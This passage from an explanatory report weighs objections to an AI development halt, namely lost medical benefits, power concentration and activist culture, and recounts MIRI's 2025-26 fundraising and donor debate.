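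Chip production would probably slow somewhat during a pause even without a limit, because companies that couldn't train larger models would have less reason to buy hardware. They would still need plenty of it to run existing models for customers.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

According to Tech Brew, 54% of the researchers in the University College London survey saw more benefits than risks in AI, and 9% saw more risks. Three quarters named better access to education as a likely benefit, and 57% named better access to healthcare. A halt would still allow the use of existing models and narrower work such as drug discovery. But if general-purpose AI would have found cures that narrow systems miss, some people would die because those cures were delayed.

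The number of lives lost to a halt depends on guesses about how many deaths more advanced AI would prevent and how long the halt would delay it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent 5% of those deaths and a halt delays it by ten years, the halt leads to 30 million deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive now, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save more lives than that. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate should find that easy to believe. If AI would instead prevent half of all deaths, perhaps by slowing ageing, and the halt lasts thirty years, it leads to 900 million deaths and would need to reduce the chance of extinction by about 11 points. This objection therefore depends as much on how far AI would improve medicine and whether a halt would last very long as on the chance of extinction.

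A halt also needs an authority strong enough to enforce it, and Dean Ball expects such an authority to end up controlling superintelligence. The safety leaders' survey supports his worry, because respondents most wanted the field to work on the danger of people seizing power. Memos written for the summit similarly argued that a dictatorship built with obedient AI might be as serious a danger as failing to align AI.

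Supporters of a halt usually answer the fear of tyranny by arguing that a government without superintelligence is easier to resist than a government or company that has it. That argument is persuasive while the halt lasts, but much less so about its end, when MIRI's plan would leave a single internationally supervised project to resume development. People who fear tyranny and people who fear extinction could both support a halt that required many countries to agree before development restarted, but more vetoes would also prolong the halt and increase the benefits lost.

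### Unlikely policies and activist culture

Neel Nanda's preference for policies with a better chance of passing makes sense for organizations too. Legislators have little time for AI, and working on an international treaty leaves them less time for incident reporting or outside testing. An unpopular demand can also reduce support for moderate ones, as Zvi Mowshowitz believes happened after the 2023 pause letter.

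Campaigners answer that groups can divide the work, and that some of the powers needed for a halt would be useful even without a halt. A respondent to the safety leaders' survey gave another reason to begin early, arguing that governments will act quickly if AI causes a crisis that most people survive, and that their response may depend on small differences in what people had prepared and explained beforehand. This supports having a treaty draft ready, but it doesn't show how much of the field's effort should go into promoting it before a crisis.

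Ngo worried more about how campaigning would affect the people who took part than about wasted lobbying. He imagined two futures for AI safety. In one, it resembled early computer hacking, full of people who enjoyed experimenting with models and came to understand them well. In the other, it resembled the environmental movement, in which he thought members might exaggerate risks to win support and drive away competent researchers. He had already heard of people who hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because it felt like contributing to the problem.

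Ngo worried more that activists would come to oppose useful research. Some environmentalists reject nuclear power or carbon capture because they think these might make people feel better without solving the real problem. Similarly, Ngo thought people who considered alignment impossibly hard could begin to treat interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as mere publicity for AI companies.

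Several readers objected that Ngo had compared the best version of research with the worst version of activism. One described the opposite case, in which researchers might make slow progress on interesting problems, attract talented people who then went to work on making AI more capable, and run out of time. In the same case, a broad movement might win national laws and international cooperation, as environmentalists helped to do for clean energy. A former organizer of Fridays for Future, the school climate strikes, said the movement had constantly told people to listen to scientists, though the organizer was embarrassed by its opposition to nuclear power. Another reader said Ngo's preferred future sounded like more fun and was also his job. Someone else said he should mention that he worked for OpenAI, and he added this within an hour.

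Ngo replied that he too would like AI development to go more slowly and was not asking anyone to stop campaigning for a pause. He wanted campaigners to think about the culture they were creating. He also thought that people do better research when they are excited by a problem, so a gloomy movement would lead to worse research.

Events since then partly support each side. Elmore's tone has put off some people who agree with her about a pause, which is roughly what Ngo predicted. But safety researchers marched beside activists in 2026, and MIRI, whose leaders are among the most pessimistic people in the field, still supports a little alignment research of its own. A campaign can damage relations with researchers without turning against research, and its organizers have some control over whether either happens.

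### Who pays for the campaign

MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, also tested whether donors would support its move into campaigning. MIRI asked for $6 million and raised about $3.4 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Individual supporters gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which finances work on extinction risks, contributed $1.6 million in matching money.

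MIRI had been unsure whether donors who had funded mathematics would also fund public campaigning. Of its roughly 350 donors, 155 had given before, and they provided 62% of the individual donations. The other 195 were new and tended to give less.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the organization's original fundraising goal. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest funders of AI safety, gave it $10 million.

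| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual donors in the fundraiser | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 10% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |

The $16.3 million total would fund MIRI for about two years at the $8 million it expected to spend in 2026. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled, so it can hire with more confidence and spend less time fundraising. But three fifths of the new money came from one person, so the campaign depends heavily on his judgement. His gift shows that a major funder no longer considers a halt too radical to support, but it isn't evidence that the campaign works.

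Some potential donors wanted evidence of results before giving. When MIRI advertised the fundraiser on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked for a list of its recent work and what each project had cost. An employee answered that MIRI wanted donors who would fund many experiments, most of which would fail, in the hope of an occasional "home run". The employee added that people who wanted to buy a known product should give MIRI less.

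The reader wasn't satisfied, and pointed out that other charities also try unusual projects and change direction, but still have to explain to donors which projects succeeded and how they can tell. Another critic added that the same millions could go to the world's poorest people, farm animals or other AI safety groups, so a campaign to change international policy deserved close examination.

In the employee's personal view, the book and the agent foundations team's work were clear successes, and the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been a good bet that produced "essentially nothing". The employee thought smaller projects with a clear goal and somebody in charge had done best. The employee was candid but mostly measured output. The book's sales and publicity show how many people the message reached, not how many changed their minds or acted on it.

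MIRI seems to agree that it needs better information, since it planned to hire someone to measure which arguments and forms of communication work. A simple way to begin would be to survey the same audience before and after an event, as the organizers of the Harvard study did. MIRI could do this with congressional staff or ordinary voters, include a comparison group that never hears the argument, and survey everyone again six months later. It could also ask what policy they support, since someone who comes away frightened of superintelligence might still prefer safety standards to a halt.
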